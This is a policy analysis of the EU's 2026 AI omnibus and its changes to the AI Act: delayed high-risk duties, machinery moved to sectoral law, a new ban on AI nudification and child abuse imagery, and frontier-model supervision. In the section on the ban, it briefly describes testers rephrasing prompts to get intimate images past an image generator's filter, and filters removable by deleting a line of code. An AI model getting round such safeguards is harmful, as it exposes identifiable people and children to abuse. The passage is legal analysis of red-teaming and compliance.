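A provider can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The 2024 act required the provider to record that decision in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement because it considered it disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That argument depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, which a public register helps outsiders check.

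AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by nine campaign groups, calls the deletion one of the Commission's worst proposals and welcomes its rejection. The groups also object that the remaining entry contains less information. Journalists will be able to see which exemption a company relies on, but not its summary of why the exemption applies. National authorities can still demand the full assessment, so those who lose information are mainly researchers, campaigners and people affected by the systems.

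#### Literacy and watermarking

The AI literacy duty had applied since February 2025, whereas most of the omnibus concerns duties that had not started. The Commission's proposal would have ended it for companies. The final version keeps a duty but adds that companies need not guarantee "any specific level" of literacy for any individual. This weakens the duty only slightly, since the old wording already asked only for companies' best efforts and was hard to enforce.

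The grace period for watermarking covered only systems launched before 2 August 2026 and ended on 2 December that year.

#### Smaller firms and sensitive data

The omnibus helps small mid-caps most by lowering their maximum fines. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. The higher figure applies to large companies, but the lower one now applies to small mid-caps. A firm with 600 employees and €100 million in turnover faces a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million. The change does not lower the maximum fine for using a prohibited practice. Small mid-caps may also use a shorter form for their technical documentation, although the safety requirements stay the same.

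The sensitive-data clause is harder to classify because it loosens data protection without weakening an AI duty. To find out whether a hiring system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law generally forbids it to process. The clause now lets more companies use such data for this purpose, under conditions that include strict access controls and deletion afterwards. This could help companies find discrimination, but AlgorithmWatch and its partners fear that, combined with the data omnibus, the clause will turn an exception into routine practice.

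One change tightened the rules. When a company adapts another firm's AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider must now disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it has ruled out such use in advance. Legislators also made it possible to fine providers that breach this duty.

### What counts as a safety component

AI inside a regulated product usually counts as high-risk because it is a safety component. Under the original definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure could endanger people or property. The omnibus keeps both tests but defines the first. A component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to health and safety.

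Under new paragraphs in the act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a feature that adjusts a lift's speed only to save electricity would still be a safety component if a fault could make the lift drop.

The narrowing is small because the test based on failure remains, but it appears to create a gap. The exception for dangerous failures mentions only health and safety, while the general definition also mentions property. An optimisation feature that could ruin a warehouse full of goods without hurting anyone therefore no longer seems to count as high-risk. Another new paragraph also excludes products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

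The Commission's draft classification guidelines do not yet settle how this will work. They appeared twelve days after the political deal but before the new definition became law. One of their main points should survive. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission treats the AI Act's definition as independent of those in product laws, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by showing that a component falls outside the machinery rules' definition. Borderline cases will therefore depend on the AI Act's new wording.

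The final guidelines will have to address providers whose stated purpose differs from how their product works. A company might market a system that slows a vehicle near obstacles as "smoother driving". The system could avoid the high-risk category under the purpose test alone, but probably not under the failure test. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, the day before the new definition appeared in the Official Journal, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, and the European Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

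### Two ways of handing duties to sectoral law

The AI Act's first annex sorts product laws into two lists. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Almost none of these duties apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's own rules instead.

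The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's core requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must ensure a "consistent" level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties start for other products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the EU is not abandoning high-risk requirements for machines. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers will in principle avoid a second conformity assessment for the AI component.

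That benefit may be smaller than it sounds. The AI Act already made the AI check part of the existing product assessment and let manufacturers combine their risk and quality procedures. Legislators list these mechanisms in the omnibus's preamble and write that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but a few paragraphs later they cite possible overlaps to justify machinery's move.

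For products that remain in Section A, Parliament and the Council instead agreed that the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where a product law gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For example, medical-device law already requires the maker of software that checks photographs for skin cancer to manage risks, so the Commission could reasonably waive the AI Act's parallel risk-management process. But if that law did not require training images to represent all skin tones, the AI Act's data rules would still have to apply.

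The two methods differ most if the Commission does nothing. If it doesn't identify equivalent rules for medical devices, device makers must meet the full AI Act from August 2028. But if it doesn't write new rules for machinery, machinery makers will have no equivalent AI duties.

### An emergency brake on a forklift

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), gives the example of a warehouse forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake by hand. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault.

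Suppose a manufacturer first sells this forklift in September 2027, and machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. Under the original AI Act, the braking system would have been high-risk because it exists to prevent injury and because its failure could cause one. The manufacturer would have had to test it for foreseeable dangers, such as people crouching or partly hidden, and use training data suited to real warehouses. The system would have had to log events automatically, which would have helped the investigation in the example. The manufacturer would also have had to monitor the forklifts after sale and report serious incidents.

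After the omnibus, the brake is still a safety component under both tests. Two ETUC writers warn that a narrower definition could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category, but that would take a further change in the law. The omnibus did change which law applies, so in September 2027 the manufacturer has to meet only the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani write that this regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is a slight overstatement, because the regulation already requires safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to record data about their decisions, although it is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The regulation does not match the AI Act on training data or quality management.

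From August 2028 the forklift's maker should face duties much like the original ones, but under machinery law. The Commission will have to decide whether forklifts of an existing design must meet them too. Until it adopts AI standards for machinery, makers can use the AI Act's standards to show they meet the new requirements.

Under the original act, an employer using a high-risk system, such as a warehouse operator, had to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it worked, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing it. The AI Act no longer imposes these duties for AI safety components in machinery, and they are not among the provisions that the Commission has to carry over. General workplace-safety law still binds the employer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its consolidated text that governments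 can still adopt rules on AI at work that favour workers. But the transfer removes a specific right to information at EU level, and nobody has promised a replacement.

### Three readings of the omnibus

#### The trade unions: protection lost or left in limbo

For the unions, the machinery transfer is the most serious part of the omnibus. industriAll Europe called it "not a technical adjustment". Ståhl and Romani's best argument is that the law has yet to be written and standards cannot fill the gap, because they can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. Until the Commission acts, workers have to trust that it will reproduce each safeguard in full and on time. The Commission was late with its guidelines on classification, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

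The unions arguably exaggerate the immediate loss. The product duties had not started, so no forklift driver lost an existing protection on 27 July. Other products received the same one-year delay, and Parliament and the Council gave the Commission a fairly precise list of what to carry over. But the unions are right that the legal default has changed, and they have a good case on process. IndustriAll Europe asked whether the Commission had assessed the effects on workers' safety, and what evidence showed that the old arrangement was a disproportionate burden. At the time, it was also fighting the removal of protective equipment from Section A, which did not happen.

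AlgorithmWatch and its partners add that machinery law was not designed for harms such as faster work, surveillance or a loss of autonomy. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses weakens this objection to the transfer, since it includes AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour. A forklift maker that sells driver-scoring software with its vehicles will still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for that software.

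#### Vera Lúcia Raposo: cosmetic change that buys time

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from nearly the opposite side, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act overregulates and that the new changes are "more cosmetic than real". Raposo attributes the act's problems to its design. Standards written for every sector at once may be of little use in any of them, and too few independent bodies can assess a product under several laws. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still lack it in December 2027.

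Raposo had hoped for more from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision. The omnibus gave governments an extra year, until August 2027, to open one. The AI Office may now run an EU-level sandbox, but this does not solve the underlying problem that companies accept close scrutiny and get little in return. They can avoid administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, though they remain liable for any harm they cause.

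The argument about time is persuasive only if the standards stay late. If KAN's expectation was right, the delay will have served its stated purpose, and the better criticism will be that it was too long for products. The omnibus also addresses the shortage of assessors by removing some paperwork, though this won't create new expertise. Bodies already approved under product laws can assess AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, and they have until January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

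"Cosmetic" fairly describes the change to the literacy duty, and perhaps the new definition of a safety component, but not the transfer of machinery, which Raposo does not discuss.

#### The Commission: the same protection on workable dates

The Commission presents the omnibus as a way of making the existing rules work. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a reply to the committee that represents employers, workers and other groups in EU lawmaking, describes the aim as reducing administrative burdens "while upholding fundamental rights". The practical case is strong because, without standards, each company would have had to guess what "adequate" accuracy or "suitable" data meant, and national authorities might have reached different answers. Large companies could have paid lawyers to work it out, while small ones might have kept a useful product off the market. Applying the rules from 2026 would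 have produced some protection, but also a good deal of wasted work.

This supports a delay, but it does not show that protection stayed the same. For sixteen months, people screened by AI systems for jobs or loans will go without safeguards they were due under the 2024 act. The Commission could argue that those safeguards would have been weak without standards, which is plausible for technical requirements such as accuracy. It is less plausible for duties such as keeping logs or telling workers that a system is in use, because companies could have met those without waiting for standards.

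The Commission also defended not carrying out an impact assessment by calling its amendments "technical in nature" and saying they would not affect which systems the act regulated or the substantive requirements for them. Even if that describes the proposal accurately, it cannot justify the final text, because Parliament and the Council changed both the systems covered and the requirements. The Commission's estimate of €297 million to €433 million in savings also doesn't reflect the final text, since it predates the machinery transfer.

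### Scoring the changes

The effects of the changes vary so much between systems that a single score would be misleading. The table leaves out the literacy and watermarking duties, which apply well beyond high-risk systems.

| Point | Listed uses, such as hiring | Machinery | Other regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Same | Diluted: employers lose their AI Act duties | Slightly diluted: narrower definition of a safety component |
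| Content | Slightly diluted: thinner public register | Reshaped for manufacturers, if the new rules match the old | Mostly the same; depends on how the Commission uses its equivalence power |
| Start date | Diluted: 16 months later | Diluted: 12 months later, with no fallback if the Commission is late | Diluted: 12 months later |
| Supervisor | Reshaped: the AI Office takes over some systems | Reshaped: machinery authorities | Mostly the same |
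| Enforcement | Diluted for small mid-caps | Penalties under machinery law instead of the AI Act | Diluted for small mid-caps |

Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, must now request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority rather than directly from the company. They keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the company themselves. If the surveillance authority is slow or short of staff, investigations into discrimination could take longer.

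The change in penalties for machinery could strengthen or weaken protection. The AI Act sets common maximum fines, whereas the Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to national governments. A country with tough product-safety enforcement might protect forklift drivers better than a new AI authority would have, while a country with low fines might protect them less.

The later start dates are the clearest weakening of the rules, and most of the harm will fall on people whom AI systems assess for work, credit or public services before December 2027. The machinery transfer could prove harmless or be the most damaging change, and Parliament and the Council will have only limited control over the outcome. They can reject the Commission's machinery rules within two months, or four if they extend the period, but they cannot amend them. If the draft rules left out one safeguard, rejecting them close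 to the August 2028 deadline could leave machinery without any of the others.

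## The EU ban on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material

The AI omnibus also added a ban to the AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include this ban. Members of Parliament pushed for it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

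### From the Grok scandal to the final text

In January 2026, X users used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, often by swapping their clothes for bikinis. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images. They could use existing laws on online platforms and personal data, but the EU had no explicit rule against selling software that digitally undresses people in images.

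Members of Parliament who wanted such a rule needed a bill already under way, and the AI omnibus amended the right act and was moving quickly. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of the two members steering the omnibus through Parliament, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March, according to MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus*. On 18 March, Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees backed a position that included the ban, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its position, with the ban, on 26 March.

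The ban appears to have widened during the spring. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, which announced the committee vote, describes only a ban on intimate images of real people, with an exemption for systems whose safety measures effectively stop users from making them. The deal of 7 May also covers child sexual abuse material. In Parliament's announcement of that deal, McNamara called the ban on nudification apps "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" and mentioned child abuse material separately, so the clause on that material was probably added in talks with the Council.

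### What providers and users may not do

A provider breaks the law if it puts a system on the EU market with the intended purpose of making the banned material. Even without that intent, a provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if its system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. These safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any observed or reported misuse.

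The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards in recital 12 of the preamble. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse requests, screen prompts and outputs, restrict how customers use the system, look for signs of abuse and act on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This test is looser than the binding article's wording, "reliably prevent". Courts will probably follow the preamble, because no filter catches everything and the stricter test would make almost every capable image generator illegal.

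The ban is narrower for users. A deployer violates it only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A designer who makes advertisements with a poorly protected generator does not violate the ban if it accidentally produces an intimate image. The AI Act also does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons as deployers, and the omnibus did not change that definition. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although criminal law may apply.

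The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons and nudes that resemble nobody in particular. People can consent, but they have to agree explicitly to the AI-generated image, so having posed for a nude photograph is not enough. Doctors may make such images to treat a patient who cannot consent. Editing an existing intimate image is lawful if the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

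Legislators also excluded partially nude images that show no intimate parts, so the ban probably would not cover many of the bikini pictures that caused the Grok scandal.

The ban on child abuse material covers wholly synthetic material, and consent is no defence. The law makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for police investigating a crime. Legislators wrote in the preamble that this exception includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix it. Trying to generate such material is the most direct way to test whether a system will produce it, and without the exception doing so would usually be a crime. Because the defence depends on national law, a test that is lawful in one country may be illegal in another.

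Violating the ban carries the AI Act's highest maximum fine, which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. The AI Office enforces the ban against systems, such as Grok, that are built into very large platforms, and against most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities enforce it against all other systems.

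### Three cases

Suppose a company with €2 million in yearly turnover runs a website that promises to remove the clothes from any photograph. The site is illegal because of its purpose, however good its other filters are. The company could stay in business only by limiting the service to images of people who consent, and legislators expect such services to collect and demonstrate that consent reliably. A checkbox where the uploader promises that the woman pictured agreed would hardly be enough.

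The maximum fine for the company is €140,000, or 7% of its turnover. An authority could also order it to withdraw the service, but neither measure would achieve much against a company with no staff or assets in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, though the sites had more than four months' notice.

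The safeguards rule matters more for a general image generator. Suppose one blocks the word "naked", but testers who upload a photograph and rephrase their request get an intimate image in 30 of 100 attempts. The result is foreseeable and reproducible, and rephrasing a request is not a significant technical modification, so the provider is breaking the law. Suppose the provider then adds a second model that checks every image before the user sees it, and the success rate falls to one in 1,000. If people make 200,000 attempts a month, they will still get about 200 images. The law sets no acceptable rate. The provider's best defence would be that no competitor does better and that it fixes each weakness people report.

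The hardest case is an openly released system, which anyone can download and alter. Suppose a developer carefully removes intimate images from the training data before release, but a user then retrains the model on thousands of pornographic pictures and offers it online as an undressing service. The user becomes the provider of a system with an illegal purpose. The original developer is probably not liable, because the misuse took significant technical work.

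The developer would probably also be liable if its only safeguard had been a filter that anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. Add-on files, which one person trains and thousands of others install in minutes, fall between these two cases. Only making such a file takes skill, and legislators did not specify whether the maker's effort or the user's counts. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The preamble calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, which might mean improving the next version.

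### A safety duty in the form of a ban

The safeguards rule is in effect a new safety duty on general-purpose generators. A provider must anticipate misuse before launch, keep up with the best available protections and correct failures afterwards. The duty applies to companies of any size, whether or not their systems count as high-risk. California's SB 53, by comparison, lets frontier developers write their own safety frameworks. For this harm, the omnibus strengthened the AI Act.

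McNamara described the target more narrowly, as "systems designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people," according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. That describes purpose-built apps, but companies that sell image generators for ordinary uses will probably have to do the most to comply, since many undressing sites will ignore the law.

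The start date seems inconsistent with legislators' stated reason for postponing the high-risk rules, that companies lacked technical standards. The ban took effect about four months after publication without any standards of its own. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which date from February 2025, do not cover the ban. Providers therefore have to work out what "adequate" means while facing the act's heaviest fines.

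This difference can reasonably be defended, because a company may need a technical standard to measure the accuracy of hiring software but doesn't need one to recognise an intimate image of a stranger. Still, legislators were willing to make a loosely worded duty apply quickly when they thought the harm was urgent.

The new duty also does not cover other harmful outputs, such as forged identity documents. Providers need some evidence that their safeguards work, but they do not have to commission an outside test, publish their results or report failures to the authorities. The clause places no duties on app stores, web hosts or payment companies, which help undressing services reach customers.

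The ban may also fail to cover models released on their own. It applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component until someone adds something like a user interface. A developer that publishes only a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could argue that it has not put a system on the market. Legislators mention open-source releases in the preamble, so they evidently wanted the ban to cover at least some of them, but a court may have to decide which ones.

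### Did the ban win votes for the rest?

The omnibus delays safeguards for job applicants and bans software that digitally undresses people, so it looks like a clear example of a ban attached to a deregulatory package. The table shows how each political group voted in the full Parliament, listing votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The March figures are tallied from the lists of names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and the June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

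| Group | Negotiating position, 26 March | Final text, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 / 0 / 0 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Social democrats | 101 / 2 / 3 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew (liberals) | 57 / 0 / 12 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens | 38 / 7 / 3 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| The Left | 9 / 25 / 3 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 74 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
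| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 83 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 25 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| Members without a group | 15 / 11 / 0 | 9 / 14 / 5 |
| **Total** | **569 / 45 / 23** | **423 / 57 / 174** |

Abstentions do not count towards the result, so the final text passed by 423 votes to 57. More than 180 supporters would have had to vote against it instead to defeat it. The social democrats, the Greens and the Left, the groups most likely to dislike the deregulation, supplied 157 of the votes in favour. If the package had lacked the ban and all 157 had voted against it, it would still have passed by 266 to 214. The March vote was even less close. The EPP and the three groups to its right cast 349 votes in favour, more than the number of other members who took part.

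This calculation assumes that the right would have voted the same way without the ban, which is not certain. In June, 135 members of the three groups to the right of the EPP abstained, enough to defeat the package if they had joined a revolt on the left. The Patriots also moved to reject the deal before the final vote, and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Only 57 members then voted against the deal, so at least 78 of those who had voted to reject it did not oppose it in the final vote. Some may have feared that voters would think they were defending child abuse material.

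A simpler explanation is that they wanted the delay. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller of the ECR announced in advance that his group would abstain because the simplification did not go far enough. The Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations had the same complaint. Members who want less regulation have little reason to defeat a postponement less than seven weeks before the duties begin. If the left had withdrawn its support, the EPP could also have offered these groups more deregulation, much as it turned to the right for a majority on sustainability reporting.

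#### The Greens, the Left and the centre

Any votes that the ban won for the package probably came from the Greens. They and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act, according to Pisonero Hernández, but both welcomed the ban. Most Greens then voted for the package. The Left voted against it by 31 to 8, so welcoming the ban was not enough to make a group accept the rest of the package. The ban did not win over most French members either, as 57 abstained and 7 voted in favour. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes large-scale abstention among French liberals and socialists.

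McNamara's comments give the coalition claim some support. After the committee vote in March, he welcomed a compromise acceptable to most of Parliament and "at least the centrist parties", and added that it included the ban. He said this before the full Parliament voted, so it is better evidence than a later explanation would be. But he justified the ban as something citizens expected, and did not say that any group had demanded it in return for its votes. In the same announcement, Arba Kokalari of the EPP, who led work on the legislation with him, spoke only about relief for companies, so the two seem to have been presenting one text to different audiences.

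The ban may have affected which majority passed the package more than whether it passed. It gave social democrats and liberals an achievement to point to, and with their support the EPP did not have to rely on the right. That may have helped keep safeguards such as the public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. This explanation is plausible, but no public statement by the negotiators confirms it.

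#### The deadline and the demand for a ban

The August deadline explains the majority better than the ban does. The Commission proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, and by spring 2026 even many supporters of the high-risk rules could see that the standards would not be ready. Parliament planned its first meeting with the Council for the day of its March vote, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). When the two sides reached a deal in May, the Council's negotiator, Marilena Raouna of Cyprus, praised both the protection of children and the institutions' ability to "act swiftly" (Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape*).

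There was also real demand for a ban, which Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) attributes to public anger over sexualised deepfakes. The scandal came after the Commission's proposal and before Parliament settled its position, which fits that explanation. If the ban's supporters used the omnibus because it was the quickest way to pass it, then the omnibus helped the ban pass rather than the ban helping the omnibus.

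The ban probably made it easier for some Greens and social democrats to support a package they had doubts about, but it is unlikely to have created the majority. The voting record is not conclusive. Parliament held no recorded vote on the package before the ban was added, and none of the 30 roll calls on the file in the March record is labelled as a vote on the ban. It is therefore impossible to compare support for the package with and without the ban, or to identify members who would have accepted one part and rejected the other.

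Parliament did not accept a longer delay to the high-risk rules in its talks with the Council. The final dates are the ones its committees had already backed in March. On watermarking, the committees wanted existing systems to comply by 2 November 2026, and the final text gave them until 2 December. That extra month may have been a small concession in exchange for the ban. The talks were closed, so Parliament may have made other, less visible concessions.

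## Frontier-model duties in the EU's 2026 AI omnibus

The AI omnibus left the AI Act's duties on developers of frontier models almost unchanged. Developers have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original act. The omnibus mainly changed who supervises the products that companies build on these models.

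### The duties on model developers

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The first tier requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Most providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

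The second tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and would cross it at 20 trillion tokens, with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

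A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which matters because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. It can change the threshold without new legislation.

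Article 55 places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could create in the EU. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The act does not require outside approval before release, and it sets no fixed level of acceptable risk.

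The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. Before releasing a model, it must assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then reports the results to the AI Office. If the model plays a part in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days after learning of it to send a first report.

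Signing is voluntary, but a company that complies with the act in another way has to show that its method is adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that refused. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests for information.

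### What the omnibus changed, article by article

| Articles of the AI Act | Subject | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 51–52 | Which models pose systemic risk, and notifying the Commission | None |
| 53–54 | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, EU representative | None |
| 55 | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | None |
| 56 | Codes of practice | The Commission can no longer give a code general validity |
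| 64 | The AI Office | A new promise of "adequate resources" |
| 75 | Supervision of systems built on models | Rewritten, with four new articles on powers |
| 88–94 | Supervision of model developers | None |
| 101 | Fines for model developers | None |

The change to Article 56 slightly weakens the Code. Under the 2024 act, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a detailed legal measure that needs no vote in Parliament, and so give it general validity throughout the EU. Now it can only publish whether it considers a code adequate. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify this by citing the codes' "limited legal effect", since following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Signatories can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The power to approve codes might have put more pressure on Meta, but general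 validity probably would not have turned a voluntary code into an obligation. The Commission can still write common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate.

One small change adds to developers' duties. A company that supplies part of someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The omnibus explicitly adds AI models to the list of such parts and allows fines for breaching this requirement. Because the requirement belongs to the high-risk rules, it will not apply before December 2027.

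Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Legislators changed the transition periods for high-risk systems and watermarking but did not extend this one.

They also left the enforcement date alone. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported on 3 August that the powers had taken effect the day before. Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence:

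- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If these are insufficient, or if independent experts warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. For this it can request access through a programming interface, or to the source code.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

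The duties on models therefore keep the same scope, content, start date and supervisor, apart from the small changes to the Code and to supply agreements. The legal powers to enforce the duties are also unchanged.

### More power over products than over models

The AI Act classes ChatGPT as a system and the GPT models that generate its answers as general-purpose models. Under the 2024 act, the AI Office could already supervise a system if the system's provider had also developed its model. The omnibus made this supervision exclusive and extended it to providers in the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

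The table applies the new division to some invented cases.

| Company and system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A developer sells a chatbot built on its own model | AI Office |
| The developer's subsidiary sells a hiring tool built on that model | AI Office |
| An independent start-up sells a hiring tool built on the same model | National authority |
| A very large social network includes an assistant built on another company's model | AI Office |
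| A bank trains its own model and uses it to score borrowers | National authority |
| A hospital uses the developer's chatbot | National authority, for the hospital's own duties |

The bank falls under one of several exceptions. National authorities also keep responsibility for AI in products covered by EU safety law, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, along with systems that police or border authorities provide. These exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms.

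There is a good case for centralising supervision. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. A developer that sells one chatbot across the EU also benefits from having one supervisor instead of 27.

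The disadvantage is that nobody else can step in if the AI Office is slow. A national authority that suspects a chatbot of breaking the AI Act has to send the AI Office a reasoned request and may wait four months to hear whether it will act. If the AI Office declines, the authority cannot itself enforce the Act against the provider.

The omnibus gave the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's approval where national law requires it. They can order the company to explain how a system works and to preserve data. If a company under investigation commits to changing its behaviour, the AI Office can make that commitment binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks the commitment. Competition authorities settle many cases this way.

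The AI Office can now fine companies for any breach of the act involving these systems, including breaches for which the original act listed no specific fine. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. A company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day it refused an inspection.

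These powers don't extend to the model duties in Article 55. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and access from a model's developer and fine it for refusing, but the Act doesn't provide for searching the developer's offices or imposing daily penalties. This is odd because the dangerous capabilities originate in the model. The AI Office may, however, use what it learns from inspecting a system for any purpose under the AI Act, which seems to include checking the model duties. That narrows the gap, but an inspection has to concern a system under the AI Office's supervision, so it would be of little help with a model that a developer tests internally and has not released.

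### Why the model duties survived

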